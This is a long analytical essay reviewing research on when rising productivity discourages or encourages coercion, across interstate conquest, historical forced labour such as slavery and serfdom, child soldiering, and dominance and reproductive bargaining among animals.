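Gartzke explains the shift by dividing what states want into resources and policies. One state can use a piece of land or a barrel of oil only by keeping it from others. But many states can benefit at once when a hostile government falls or a neighbour gives up a weapons programme. In the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein fought to capture Kuwait's oil and cash. Allies would have wanted a share, and Iraq fought alone. The United States wanted to restore Kuwait's borders, an aim that lost no value when others shared it, and at least 33 other countries joined its coalition.

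If richer states fight less over territory, their conflicts should cause fewer deaths, because battles over territory tend to be especially bloody. Gartzke tests this with three datasets on wars, disputes and armed conflicts. As development increases, battle deaths decline both for developed states and for their opponents. Better armour and field hospitals could explain why rich countries lose fewer soldiers, but not why they kill fewer. More precise weapons might explain some of that, but Gartzke finds that the change in motives explains the decline better than any change in military ability.

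Gartzke does not think that development makes states virtuous. He expects clashes between developed countries to be particularly bloody when a conflict over policy is of fundamental importance, as he thinks it was in the two world wars. The Second World War is an awkward example, because Germany, though highly industrial, also fought for farmland in the east. Gartzke notes the irony that German leaders demanded living space while their citizens were leaving eastern farms for jobs in Hamburg and the Ruhr.

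States can therefore conquer less without controlling less. A state that bombs another country until it changes its policy, or that replaces its government, determines what that country does without owning any of it. Rich states have moved from dispossession towards coercion. They have also left many poor countries alone, and Gartzke describes developed countries as now broadly indifferent to the developing world.

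Coercion makes sense for a state with expensive labour because a threat that works costs very little, and even a bombing campaign uses far fewer people than an occupation. But a state that overthrows a government often ends up occupying the country, as the United States did in Iraq after 2003.

That war also poses a problem for the opportunity-cost argument. Coe and Markowitz find that conquest is generally unprofitable for highly productive states, even with oil as the prize, yet the United States chose to fight in Iraq. Perhaps its leaders thought a change of government justified the cost, or perhaps they badly underestimated it. If they underestimated it, a high opportunity cost is less of a deterrent than the calculation suggests, because it deters only leaders who foresee it.

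### Small seizures and the rule against conquest

Many scholars instead attribute the decline of conquest to the territorial integrity norm, a shared rule that states should not change borders by force. In their account, conquest dropped sharply after 1945 and nearly disappeared after 1975 because of this norm.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, came to a different view using a more comprehensive record of conquest attempts. Attempts to take whole countries became rarer, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often seize a small area first and try to avoid a war. Attackers increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

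Altman argues that if states were following a norm against taking territory, small seizures would have declined along with large ones. Seizures of small, lightly held places have not declined, so he thinks states are trying to avoid war rather than following such a norm. Gartzke also doubts the explanation from norms. He asks why seizing a neighbour's land should have become morally unacceptable while developed countries use force more than before for other political ends.

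Small seizures fit the cost argument fairly well. Conquering the Gulf would take a large army for years, so the value of soldiers' time matters a great deal. Taking an empty island might need fifty soldiers for a weekend, so even very productive soldiers would give up little. High productivity therefore protects large, well-defended places much more than small, empty ones. An empty island is rarely worth much money, though. States that take one may want a military position or national prestige, and a state that wants prestige is no longer treating control purely as a means to wealth.

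Greenland, with about 57,000 people, is a possible target of this sort for a rich state. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the US presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to gain control of it. An invasion would need few American soldiers, so their high productivity in civilian work would do little to deter one. The reaction of Denmark and its allies would be a stronger deterrent. The economic gain would also be small, since the United States already has a military base there and mining companies can apply for licences.

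Norms may still matter by making conquest worse for the conqueror. In the clearest case, Iraq overran Kuwait within days, but other countries intervened and made the invasion a disaster for Iraq. Many of those countries were rich and had little to gain from conquests of their own. If rich states prefer to buy oil in an open market, they have a selfish reason to stop others from seizing it, and the rule against conquest may be one of the policies they fight to impose. A weak state's safety then depends less on whether its neighbour finds conquest profitable and more on whether powerful outsiders will intervene.

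### Russia in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was large and costly. Gartzke admits that it surprised many experts, who had thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing, but argues that it made no sense by the economic and political standards of prosperous nations. Gartzke calls the belief that territory brings great power in this century "nostalgic, at best".

That may be a correct judgement of the war, but it is a risky defence of the theory. If every conquest the theory fails to predict counts as nostalgia, no war could count against it. A better defence is that Russia is not the kind of state the theory predicts will be peaceful. When Russia invaded, the World Bank classed it as an upper-middle-income country. It relied heavily on oil and gas exports, and it had a large army and much lower wages than Western Europe. That is close to Boehmer and Sobek's description of the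 states most likely to fight.

Russia also sought both territory and control over Ukraine's policy. Its forces first drove towards Kyiv, apparently to replace the government. After that failed, the fighting centred on the east and south, and in September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, parts of which it did not control. In 2014 it had taken Crimea almost without a fight, much as in the seizures Altman describes, although Crimea had about two million inhabitants and Ukrainian troops. A state that has seized territory this easily may expect the next seizure to be easy too.

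Russia's war in Ukraine is weak evidence about states richer than Russia, and a single case can't overturn a pattern across more than a century of data. It is stronger evidence against the idea that conquest had become too unprofitable for any major power to attempt. Russia could have bought Ukrainian grain and steel for a tiny fraction of what the war cost. Its leaders either expected a quick victory or wanted something that trade could not provide, and productivity gives little protection against an attacker in either case.

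## Does higher productivity end forced labour or make it pay?

A conqueror can seize oil or grain without the owners' help, but forced labour requires the victims to do the work. Slave owners and feudal lords faced this problem, as do employers who still hold people by force or threats. Their history is directly relevant to how capability affects coercion, because their gains depend on how productive their victims are.

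### Guns, effort and pay

The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer and a worker who owns nothing. Events happen in this order:

1. The employer buys a quantity *g* of "guns", which stands for anything that makes leaving worse, such as guards, friendly courts or the confiscation of identity papers. He also offers a contract with a wage for success and a penalty for failure.
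2. The worker accepts or runs away. If she runs, she gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is her outside option and *g* is the harm he does her before she escapes.
3. If she accepts, she chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the work succeeds. The employer sees the result but not the effort. Success brings him *Px*, the price of the product times the quantity.

The employer offers the worst contract the worker will accept, so on average she ends up with *ū* − *g*. Each extra gun lets him cut the wage for success by one unit, but he pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so the gun saves him *a* on average. Guns are therefore worth more to an employer whose workers try harder. In this model, effort and coercion are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

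The employer therefore buys more guns when the worker's effort becomes more valuable to him, as it does when the product's price rises or the workplace becomes more productive. He buys fewer when the worker has a better outside option, even though he could use more guns to counter it. He must then pay the worker more for each success, so he settles for less effort, and guns save him less money.

A numerical case shows the sizes involved. Suppose that effort costs the worker −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, and that *g* guns cost the employer *g*²/2. The last gun then costs *g* and saves *a*, so he buys guns until *g* = *a*. The best effort for him to aim at satisfies

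*Px* − *ū* + ln(1 − *a*) + *a* − *a*/(1 − *a*) = 0.

The table gives results for invented values. The last column is what the worker gets on average, minus the cost of her effort.

| Situation | *Px* | *ū* | Effort | Guns | Wage for success | Penalty for failure | Worker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
| Product worth more | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.40 | −0.30 |
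| Better outside option | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Guns banned | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.40 |

When the product is worth more, the worker's wage rises from 0.71 to 0.90, but she is worse off because the penalty for failure nearly doubles. Decent pay is therefore poor evidence that a worker is treated well. When her outside option improves by 0.4, she gains 0.46, because the employer also buys fewer guns to coerce her.

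Under coercion, the employer is 0.16 better off than under a ban, and the worker is 0.60 worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always leaves the two worse off in total, even though coerced people work harder in the model. This helps to explain why the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman concluded that slaves in the American South were highly productive and that slavery may have been efficient.

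### When guards become more expensive

Acemoglu and Wolitzky hold the price of guns fixed while the worker's output becomes more valuable. This assumption leaves out the opportunity cost of force, which rises if guards could also produce more in other work.

The value of success rises by 45% between the first two rows of the table. If the price of guns also rose by 45%, the employer would buy 0.47 of them, down from 0.60. Any price rise above about 15% would make him buy fewer than 0.60. So a boom in a single crop encourages coercion more than progress across the whole economy does, because a planter in a cotton boom can still hire overseers at roughly what other trades pay.

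General progress can also discourage coercion by lowering prices. If every employer's workers produce more, the price of the product falls, and *Px* may fall with it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the overall effect of productivity is ambiguous once they allow for this. Cheaper guns, by contrast, always lead to more coercion in their model.

### Scarce labour in eastern and western Europe

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are most likely where labour is scarce. If land is plentiful, free people can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to either pay them high wages or force them to stay. The Caribbean fits this well, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed.

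Western Europe does not seem to fit. The Black Death killed a large part of its population in the fourteenth century, and many historians think the resulting shortage of workers helped to end serfdom, because serfs could find better terms in the towns. But the historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that in eastern Europe, falling populations coincided with more forced labour, known as the second serfdom.

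In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarce labour can increase or reduce coercion. With fewer workers, less food reaches the market, so its price, *P*, rises, which encourages coercion. Free employers also compete harder for the remaining workers, which raises *ū* and discourages coercion. The result depends on which effect is larger. In the numerical case, if a plague raises *Px* by 0.4 and *ū* by 0.1, the employer increases his guns from 0.60 to 0.63. If it instead raises *Px* by 0.1 and *ū* by 0.4, he reduces them to 0.55.

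Western Europe was buying a lot of eastern grain when the eastern population fell, and eastern towns were few and weak, so runaways had few places to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible explanation, but they do not measure how much prices and outside options changed in either region. The explanation resolves the logical puzzle better than the historical one, which also involves the political power of the eastern lords.

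Another effect works against Domar's, making coercion less worthwhile where workers are scarce. Some tools of coercion, such as a fort or a police force, have to be in place before an employer knows how many workers he will have. If he has only a 50% chance of finding a worker, each gun in effect costs him twice as much as it would if he were certain to find one. This may be one reason why Europeans set up harsher labour systems in more densely populated colonies, as Acemoglu found in earlier work with Simon Johnson and James Robinson.

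### Cotton, coffee and coal

The cotton gin is the best-known case of an invention that strengthened slavery. Before Eli Whitney patented it in 1794, a worker needed about a day to remove the seeds from a pound of short-staple cotton, the kind that grew across most of the South. The gin made this much faster, but people still had to pick the cotton by hand, so field labour became far more valuable. American cotton output grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 to nearly four million.

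Owners and traders also moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this kind of trade makes slaves worse off because it sends them to the most productive owners, who use the most coercion.

The gin was not the only cause of slavery's expansion. British mills were demanding more cotton every year, and slavery also expanded in Cuban sugar and Brazilian coffee, where the gin had no role. The gin's separate effect is hard to isolate because there is no comparable American South without it. But the case shows that a labour-saving machine can increase the demand for forced labour if it speeds up one stage of production and leaves another to be done by hand. A machine that picked cotton might have reduced that demand, although owners would then have had less reason to feed the pickers they no longer needed.

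Cotton picking was also easy to monitor. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers had sold into slavery, described in 1853 how slaves carried their baskets to be weighed each evening. The owner whipped anyone who brought in too little, and those who brought in more than usual could expect a higher target the next day.

Other booms had similar effects. In Puerto Rico between 1849 and 1874, the authorities forced unskilled people to work for landowners. Bobonis and Morrow found that landowners coerced workers more when the price of coffee rose, as described in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015). Saleh, in *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, gives the grain exports of eastern Europe as another example.

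Even Britain, the most advanced economy of the time, used some coercion. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers prosecuted more workers when rising prices increased the demand for labour in textiles, iron and coal. Workers could earn more elsewhere during a boom, and prosecution stopped them from leaving. As Dippel and colleagues recount, price rises did not lead to higher wages while the law was in force. After its repeal, wages rose in the counties where prosecutions had been most common, and responded more to demand.

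The evidence on prosecutions is weaker than it first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) re-examined the study in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. They reproduced its regression tables, but the results held up in only half of their further checks. One check that weakened the results compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences. If courts were busier in general during booms, employers' demand for labour would explain less of the increase in prosecutions. The rise in wages after repeal doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is better evidence that the law had held wages down.

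### Work that needs care

In 1984 the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea distinguished work that needs effort from work that needs care. Fear can make someone dig faster, but it also makes them anxious, and anxious people do delicate work badly. Careful work is also hard to supervise, because workers do different jobs and a master needs skilled overseers to judge whether each is done properly. Fenoaltea notes that even some galleys had free crews, because the better arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers.

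Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason. If a coerced worker becomes more useful to her master, he has reason to coerce her more, as Northup's owner did when he raised the target for a good picker. She therefore has reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to him, or even to damage his equipment. She benefits more from learning skills that would help her if she escaped.

If industry needs more care than farming, its growth should make forced labour less profitable. *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) tests this in Prussia. In its model, serfs receive only enough to live on, so they have no reason to take care or learn a trade, while free workers earn more by doing so. Skilled workers also make the landlord's machines more productive, so once he owns enough machines, he profits from freeing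 his serfs.

The Prussian state formally abolished serfdom in 1807, but many peasants still owed labour to their lord and had to negotiate a payment to end it. How quickly these obligations ended varied widely between counties. Ashraf and colleagues used the number of water mills per person in 1819 to measure how much industrial capital the landlords owned. Nobles owned nearly all the mills, and the counties with more of them later had more factories.

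Among 261 counties, those with more mills freed a larger share of their serfs between 1821 and 1848. After the researchers controlled for geography, towns, uprisings and many other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in mills went with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in emancipation. When they compared only counties within the same province, the figure fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers respond that mills are a rough measure of industrial capital, and that comparing within provinces discards more than a fifth of the variation in mills. That may be true, but other differences between regions could also have produced much of the pattern.

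The payments for emancipation are more convincing evidence. Serfs paid less in counties with more mills, even within the same province. If emancipation had gone faster there because serfs wanted better jobs elsewhere, they should have been willing to pay more, so the lower payments suggest that lords there were more willing to let them go. Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a tobacco manufacturer who bought three estates and built factories on them, insisted on a cheap settlement for his peasants, according to his daughter.

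Estate records also fit Fenoaltea's distinction. At an ironworks in Westphalia, serfs hauled wood and ore, while experienced charcoal burners earned high wages. Many serfs in Silesia wove linen, but one historian noted that they made the cheap cloth while free weavers made the fine cloth. Even these serfs earned a wage for each piece, so their lords did not rely on threats alone.

But modern industry does not always need this kind of care. When a factory owner breaks a job into simple steps and counts what each person produces, the job becomes more like picking cotton. Surveillance can do the same for work that was once hard to check.

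Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results depend on the employer being unable to see how hard people work. If he could see and dictate their effort, he would still buy guns to hold down wages, but the number he bought would no longer depend on the price of the product or on the worker's outside option. Having somewhere else to go benefits workers partly by making it less worthwhile for their employer to coerce them, and better monitoring would remove that benefit.

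### Where else workers can go

Prussian lords risked little by freeing their serfs, because few could leave. Many peasants had to give up between a third and two thirds of their land to get full ownership of the rest, which often left them too little to live on. Until 1842, moving permanently to another municipality required a permit and a large fee. Many freed serfs therefore went on working for the same lord for wages, and the restrictions on movement protected him from having to compete for their labour.

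Geography helped planters in the British West Indies more on some islands than on others. When slavery ended there in 1838, more than half the former slaves in many colonies left the plantations within a few months, and wages jumped. In response, planters used the legislatures, courts and police to evict people who farmed abandoned land and to jail those who resisted. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation.

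Dippel and colleagues followed 14 of these colonies until 1913. The price of sugar fell by three quarters over that time, which should have reduced the demand for labour and therefore wages. Yet wages showed no correlation with the sugar price across the colonies as a whole. The researchers' explanation is that the falling price also made planters poorer and less powerful, and so less able to stop people from farming for themselves.

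Barbados and the Virgin Islands show the difference most clearly. Barbados was so well suited to sugar that planters kept using all the available land, and sugar remained about 85% of exports. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes destroyed the plantations, and prices were too low to justify rebuilding them. Many planters gave up, and former slaves began to raise livestock on small plots. Within 20 years, relative to Barbados, wages in the Virgin Islands had risen about 2.7-fold and the share of people in jail had fallen by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of about 2%.

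Across all the colonies, wages fell by 24% where sugar stayed dominant. Where it collapsed, wages rose by 20% and incarceration fell by 53%. The sugar trade may have declined fastest on islands that were already changing in other ways, so Dippel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of the decline that hurricanes and the land's suitability for sugar could explain, and got much the same result. Planters did not cause the hurricanes, so this is stronger evidence than the link between mills and emancipation in Prussia.

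The islands also show that a worker's outside option may depend on the coercer. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, an employer's guns affect only his own worker. But runaways may end up with another employer who uses force, so each employer's guns make leaving worse for other employers' workers. If half of runaways end up with such an employer, the worker's outside option falls one for one as the average number of guns rises. Conversely, the planters who left the Virgin Islands made it harder for the rest to keep their workers.

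The most productive sugar land kept the most coercive labour system, and people gained more freedom where the main industry failed. This is the opposite of the Prussian pattern. Harvesting sugar cane required up to 90 hours of work a week, and wealthy planters could pay for politicians and police. Prussian landlords, by contrast, were investing in work that forced labourers did badly.

### Why rebels kidnap children

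A rebel leader needs soldiers who will take risks when nobody is watching, yet some rebel groups rely on kidnapped recruits. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) examined why, mainly by studying the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda. They used a sample of 1,162 households and interviews with more than 100 people the group had abducted, as The American Prospect reported.

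On his blog, the political scientist Christopher Blattman explains that capable recruits have good alternatives and run away if an armed group tries to force them. A leader can therefore reward capable people or coerce less capable ones. The leader prefers coercion only when punishment takes far fewer resources than reward. A group that uses coercion may also lose money and help from supporters who care about human rights. The Lord's Resistance Army had little such support to lose. It took children because they were easier to mislead and disorient, and less likely to escape.

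The data on how long abductees stayed broadly support this, but a commenter on the blog pointed out that the LRA regularly seized adults to carry loads and then let them go. If the data include these adults, they may overstate adults' ability to escape. Another commenter noted that someone who would make a good fighter might not have especially good prospects elsewhere. Beber and Blattman also found that African rebel groups that used more force recruited more children, though Blattman has little confidence in those data.

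The theory implies that greater capability should reduce coercion by a leader who can pay, because he can attract better recruits. A leader with guns but no money does not have that option. The LRA used force partly because it was poor, whereas the planters of Barbados used it because they were rich enough to control the courts. Both coerced people who had few ways to leave.

Workers who have no way out can sometimes be forced to do even work that requires initiative. The Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design bureau, where he led the development of a bomber. His captors could judge his work by whether the aircraft flew, even though guards could not tell how hard he was thinking. His alternative was a labour camp. The captors still relied partly on rewards, since prisoners in the bureau lived better than those in the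 camps and could hope for release, which Tupolev received in 1941.

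## When do dominant animals and people use force, and when must they bargain?

Tupolev's captors could lock him up, but they could not take an aircraft design out of his head. Many animals face a similar limit. Without courts or police to stop it, a strong animal can take whatever its strength allows, but it often needs something from a weaker animal that it can't get by force.

### Dominance and leverage

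The anthropologist Rebecca Lewis distinguishes two kinds of power over others. In *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* (Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari 2023), dominance is power that comes from a greater ability to use physical force, and leverage is power that comes from an economic advantage. *Mating First, Mating More* (Norscia, Antonacci and Palagi 2009) defines leverage more precisely, as possessing something that another animal needs but cannot get through coercion.

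A larger monkey can grab fruit from a smaller monkey's hand, so holding the fruit gives the smaller monkey no leverage, but knowing where the fruit grows might. Leverage therefore depends on the stronger party's ability to coerce as well as on what the weaker party has, and it disappears if the stronger party finds a way to take the thing by force.

Norscia and colleagues studied leverage in sifakas, lemurs whose males are no larger than the females and cannot force them to mate. They recorded 57 matings between eight males and four females in southern Madagascar. Males that groomed females more often also mated more often, but the share of fights a male won was not clearly linked to how often he mated. Females returned the grooming before the mating season but groomed less during it, while the males kept grooming them, apparently in exchange for mating. However, the evidence comes from one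 group in one season, and females may simply have let the males they already preferred groom them.

### The price of keeping a subordinate

In many species, several adults share a nest or territory but one of them has most of the young, an inequality biologists call reproductive skew. The concession model treats it as the result of a bargain, in which a dominant animal lets a subordinate have some young so that the subordinate will stay and help.

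Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, set out the mathematics. Let the number of young that the dominant would raise alone be 1. The subordinate would raise *x* alone, and the two together would raise *k*. The subordinate's share of the group's young is *p*. Relatedness, *r*, is how much one of the dominant's young counts for the subordinate compared with one of its own. The subordinate does at least as well by staying if

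*k*[*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)] ≥ *x* + *r*.

Solving for *p* gives the smallest share that will keep it in the group:

*p* = [*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)].

The animals need not calculate any of this. Natural selection favours those that behave as if they did.

Suppose the two are unrelated (*r* = 0), with *x* = 0.6 and *k* = 2. The subordinate's share is then 0.6/2 = 0.3, which gives it 0.6 young on average, the same as it would have had alone. The dominant keeps 1.4 instead of 1. In general, the dominant gains by keeping an unrelated subordinate only if *k* − *x* is more than 1. If the group could raise only 1.5 young, the dominant would be left with 0.9 and would do better to drive the subordinate out. With *k* = 2 again, a sister (*r* = 0.5) would stay for a 10% share, because she also benefits from the dominant's young.

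The effect of greater capability depends on what it improves. If the dominant learns to raise 1.5 young alone while the group still raises 2, a helper adds only 0.5 young, less than the 0.6 it receives, so the dominant no longer wants it. If the dominant's skill doubles both what it raises alone and what the group raises, it keeps the helper. The helper still gets 0.6 young, now only 15% of the total, and the dominant gets all of the increase. But if the helper's prospects elsewhere also double, its share stays at 30%. Nonacs and Hager stress that only relative productivity matters in these models.

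The model represents force through *x*. In one version, the two animals fight over the territory if they can't agree. Suppose the winner would raise 1.5 young there and the loser would raise 0.1 elsewhere. A subordinate with a 30% chance of winning expects 0.52 young from a fight, so it can hold out for 26% of the group's two young. If the dominant becomes stronger and the subordinate's chance falls to 5%, the subordinate expects 0.17 young and settles for 8.5%. The stronger dominant keeps a larger share, but the two animals still bargain rather than fight because their expected young from fighting always add up to 1.6, less than the 2 they can raise together.

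### When the dominant lacks full control

In the concession model, the dominant decides who breeds. *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* lists two other kinds of model. In restraint models, the subordinate controls its own breeding but the dominant can evict it, so the subordinate breeds as much as it can without making eviction worthwhile. In tug-of-war models, neither side has control, and each uses up effort competing for a larger share of the breeding.

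The table compares them for the unrelated pair above. In the tug-of-war, each unit of the subordinate's competitive effort is a quarter as effective as the dominant's.

| Arrangement | Dominant's young | Subordinate's young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Restraint | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tug-of-war | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Living apart | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The tug-of-war has the same form as Hirshleifer's contest at *m* = 1, and two unrelated animals always waste half of what they could have raised. On these numbers, even the subordinate would be better off under a dominant with complete control than in a struggle. Both would also do better to separate than to struggle. Nonacs and Hager report Michael Cant and Rufus Johnstone's suggestion that whichever animal has more to lose from a break-up will hold back in the struggle to prevent one. If so, a good outside option protects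 an animal even when the other hasn't offered it a deal.

*Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding* points out that a subordinate can compete without fighting, by being lazy and saving its effort for its own breeding.

The tug-of-war results, however, depend heavily on how effort is assumed to affect competitive strength. The standard version assumes that each extra unit of effort adds the same amount of strength. It predicts that the subordinate always puts in more effort than the dominant, which is not what biologists usually see. Nonacs and Hager tried S-shaped curves instead, in which a little effort adds almost nothing and a lot brings diminishing returns. With some of these curves, the subordinate competed less than the dominant or gave up entirely. They conclude that a modeller who chose suitable curves could fit any set of data.

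### How well the skew models do

Nonacs and Hager therefore looked for predictions that survive such changes. Shares should fall within the limits that make staying worthwhile for everyone, and vary with relatedness and competitive ability. They reviewed the evidence and found relatively little support for any of them. In one species of paper wasp, for example, a single female may have all the young even though her nestmates are unrelated to her. In several other species, larger wasps do not get larger shares.

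The theory is better at explaining differences between species or populations. *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew* compares cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. In one species whose helpers are mostly unrelated to the breeders, helpers are the parents of 41–56% of the young. In *Neolamprologus pulcher*, whose groups mix relatives and strangers, helpers are the parents of 2.5–19%. In a third species, whose group members are very closely related, helpers have underdeveloped sex organs. A termite experiment, *Intracolonial genetic variation affects reproductive skew and colony productivity during colony foundation*, also supports the concession model, though it notes that few earlier studies had.

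A result that matches a prediction can still have another explanation. Older subordinates tend to breed more, as we would expect if they have better prospects elsewhere and demand more to stay. But they are also stronger, so the dominant may find it harder to stop them from breeding.

An outbreak of canine parvovirus among golden jackals in the Serengeti provided an unusual test of the model. In *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* (2025), Moehlman and Hofer analysed 36 litters born between 1977 and 1990. A pair without help raised 1.17 pups on average, and a grown offspring that stayed to help added about 0.58, so *k* was about 1.5. Until 1984 a young jackal had little chance of getting its own territory, and *x* was only 0.13. The virus then killed many pups, which left fewer rivals for each vacant territory, and *x* rose to 0.42.

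Moehlman and Hofer set *r* at 0.5, so a jackal should help without getting any share of the pups as long as *x* is below about 0.25. After the virus arrived, the formula would give the helper about 23% of the pups. Yet some young jackals kept helping without breeding, and Moehlman and Hofer conclude that the dominant pair had won the conflict.

That may be right, but only two litters after 1984 had helpers. The choice of *r* is also doubtful, because a helper is a full sibling of its parents' new pups and so is as closely related to them as it would be to its own pups. When Moehlman and Hofer compare the benefits on that basis, the benefit of helping is still slightly higher than that of leaving (0.290 to 0.246), so the helpers may have stayed because it benefited them.

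In another year a subordinate female did give birth on a dominant pair's territory. Moehlman and Hofer report that she was soon dying of bite wounds beside an empty den, and they suspect the dominant female. The concession model lets the dominant decide how many young the subordinate has, but it assumes that the subordinate is free to leave and that the dominant can influence its choice only through the terms it offers. The model leaves out punishment, which can give the dominant another way to get what it wants.

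### Fish that punish idle helpers

In the fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, helpers fan and clean the eggs of a larger breeding pair. In *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*, Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023) tested whether the breeders force the helpers to do this. They used 17 groups, each with a male about 64 millimetres long, a female about 56 and a helper about 27.

The researchers covered the eggs for half an hour with a mesh that either kept every fish out or let only the small helper through. In the test that followed, only the helper could reach the eggs. The breeders were either free to attack the helper or held inside clear plastic cylinders, where the helper could see them but they couldn't touch it. Every group went through all four combinations.

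When the mesh stopped the helper from working, the male attacked it 2.9 times as often as when it could work, and the female 1.9 times as often, even though the helper had not chosen to be idle. Afterwards, helpers did much more fanning, which is tiring, but only if they had been idle and the breeders could reach them. Cleaning the eggs takes less energy, and helpers did more of it after an idle spell even when the breeders could not attack. So the sight of the breeders was enough to increase cleaning, but increasing fanning took physical contact. Once the helper was working again, the male attacked less.

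Helper fish in a tank cannot leave their group, and those in the lake usually have poor alternatives because predators kill many fish that leave. Zöttl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which large helpers dug less for their group once they had the chance to move away and breed somewhere safe. Paper wasps likewise foraged less for their group when they had better alternatives. Both results fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, in which workers with better alternatives supply less effort.

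The breeders also depend on their helpers, because they can rarely raise young alone where predators are common. Zöttl and colleagues reason that breeders should therefore not demand so much that helpers leave. But the same predators keep helpers from leaving, so danger may increase both the breeders' need for help and their power to demand it.

### Control without visible force

The breeders in this experiment controlled the helper mostly through threats and rarely used force. When the helper could work normally, a typical pair attacked it about twice in 15 minutes and threatened it about 20 times without touching it. The helper made about 16 submissive movements in that time.

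*The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews a hundred years of research on animal hierarchies. They favour defining dominance as a pattern of repeated encounters in which the same animal wins because its opponent gives way by default and does not escalate.

Giving way makes sense for an animal that can tell it would lose. A fight can injure even the winner, so both sides gain by finding out who is stronger without fighting. In the 1970s Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon watched red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. Rival stags usually began by roaring at each other, and many challengers withdrew then. Others went on to walk stiffly side by side, and closely matched pairs were the most likely to lock antlers. Some paper wasps have facial markings that show their status. Animals tend to avoid an escalated fight when the gap in fighting ability is large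 and easy to see, and are more likely to fight when the gap is small or hard to judge, or when the weaker one has nothing to lose.

Greater coercive capability can therefore reduce the amount of force used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that punishing an act of defiance takes a dominant animal 5 units of effort. If its subordinate defies it on 20 of 100 occasions, control takes 100 units. If the dominant becomes so much stronger that the subordinate defies it only once, control takes 5 units, so the dominant uses 95% less force and has more complete control. Its time would have to become 20 times as valuable before spending those 5 units meant giving up as much as spending 100 once did. So having better uses for its time deters a dominant from fighting much more than from ruling a subordinate that rarely resists.

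Dominant animals can have very different amounts of control even in peaceful groups, as cases in Nonacs and Hager's review show. Dominant female marmosets show little open aggression towards subordinate females before the subordinates breed, but may kill their infants afterwards. In a beetle that breeds communally, females don't fight either, but the young are divided among them at random and larger females have no advantage. Frequent aggression isn't always a sign of control either. In one paper wasp, the number of aggressive acts reflected how busy the nest was and had no link with which females laid the eggs.

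A lack of violence could mean that nobody is in control or that nobody dares to resist. Researchers can better distinguish the two by seeing what happens when the weaker animal stops complying, or when the stronger one loses its ability to punish. Zöttl and colleagues created both situations.

### Do animals use their alternatives?

A subordinate can also gain power by needing the other party less. In *Chimpanzees' understanding of social leverage* (2018), Sánchez-Amaro, Duguid and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees exploit this. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a rotating tray. Whoever pulled it got one slice of banana and the other chimpanzee got three, so each did best by waiting for the other to pull. One of them, the subject, could choose a private platform instead of the tray. The platform held either no food, two slices or four.

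A subject with two slices in reserve could wait for its partner to pull. If the partner did, the subject could take three slices from the tray, and otherwise it still had its two. But when subjects had two or four slices and could move first, they took the safe food in over 92% of trials. They took some account of the other chimpanzee, since they waited longer when a partner was present and the reserve was small. Partners paid no attention to what the subject had in reserve.

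The experiment used only six chimpanzees, and waiting ten seconds for one extra slice may not have seemed worth the risk. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study by Alicia Melis and others, in which low-ranking chimpanzees could gain a whole banana instead of a slice, and sometimes refused to cooperate until the dominant one accepted a more equal division. Neither chimpanzee in that study could get food alone, so the dominant one could not use its strength to get food without the other's cooperation.

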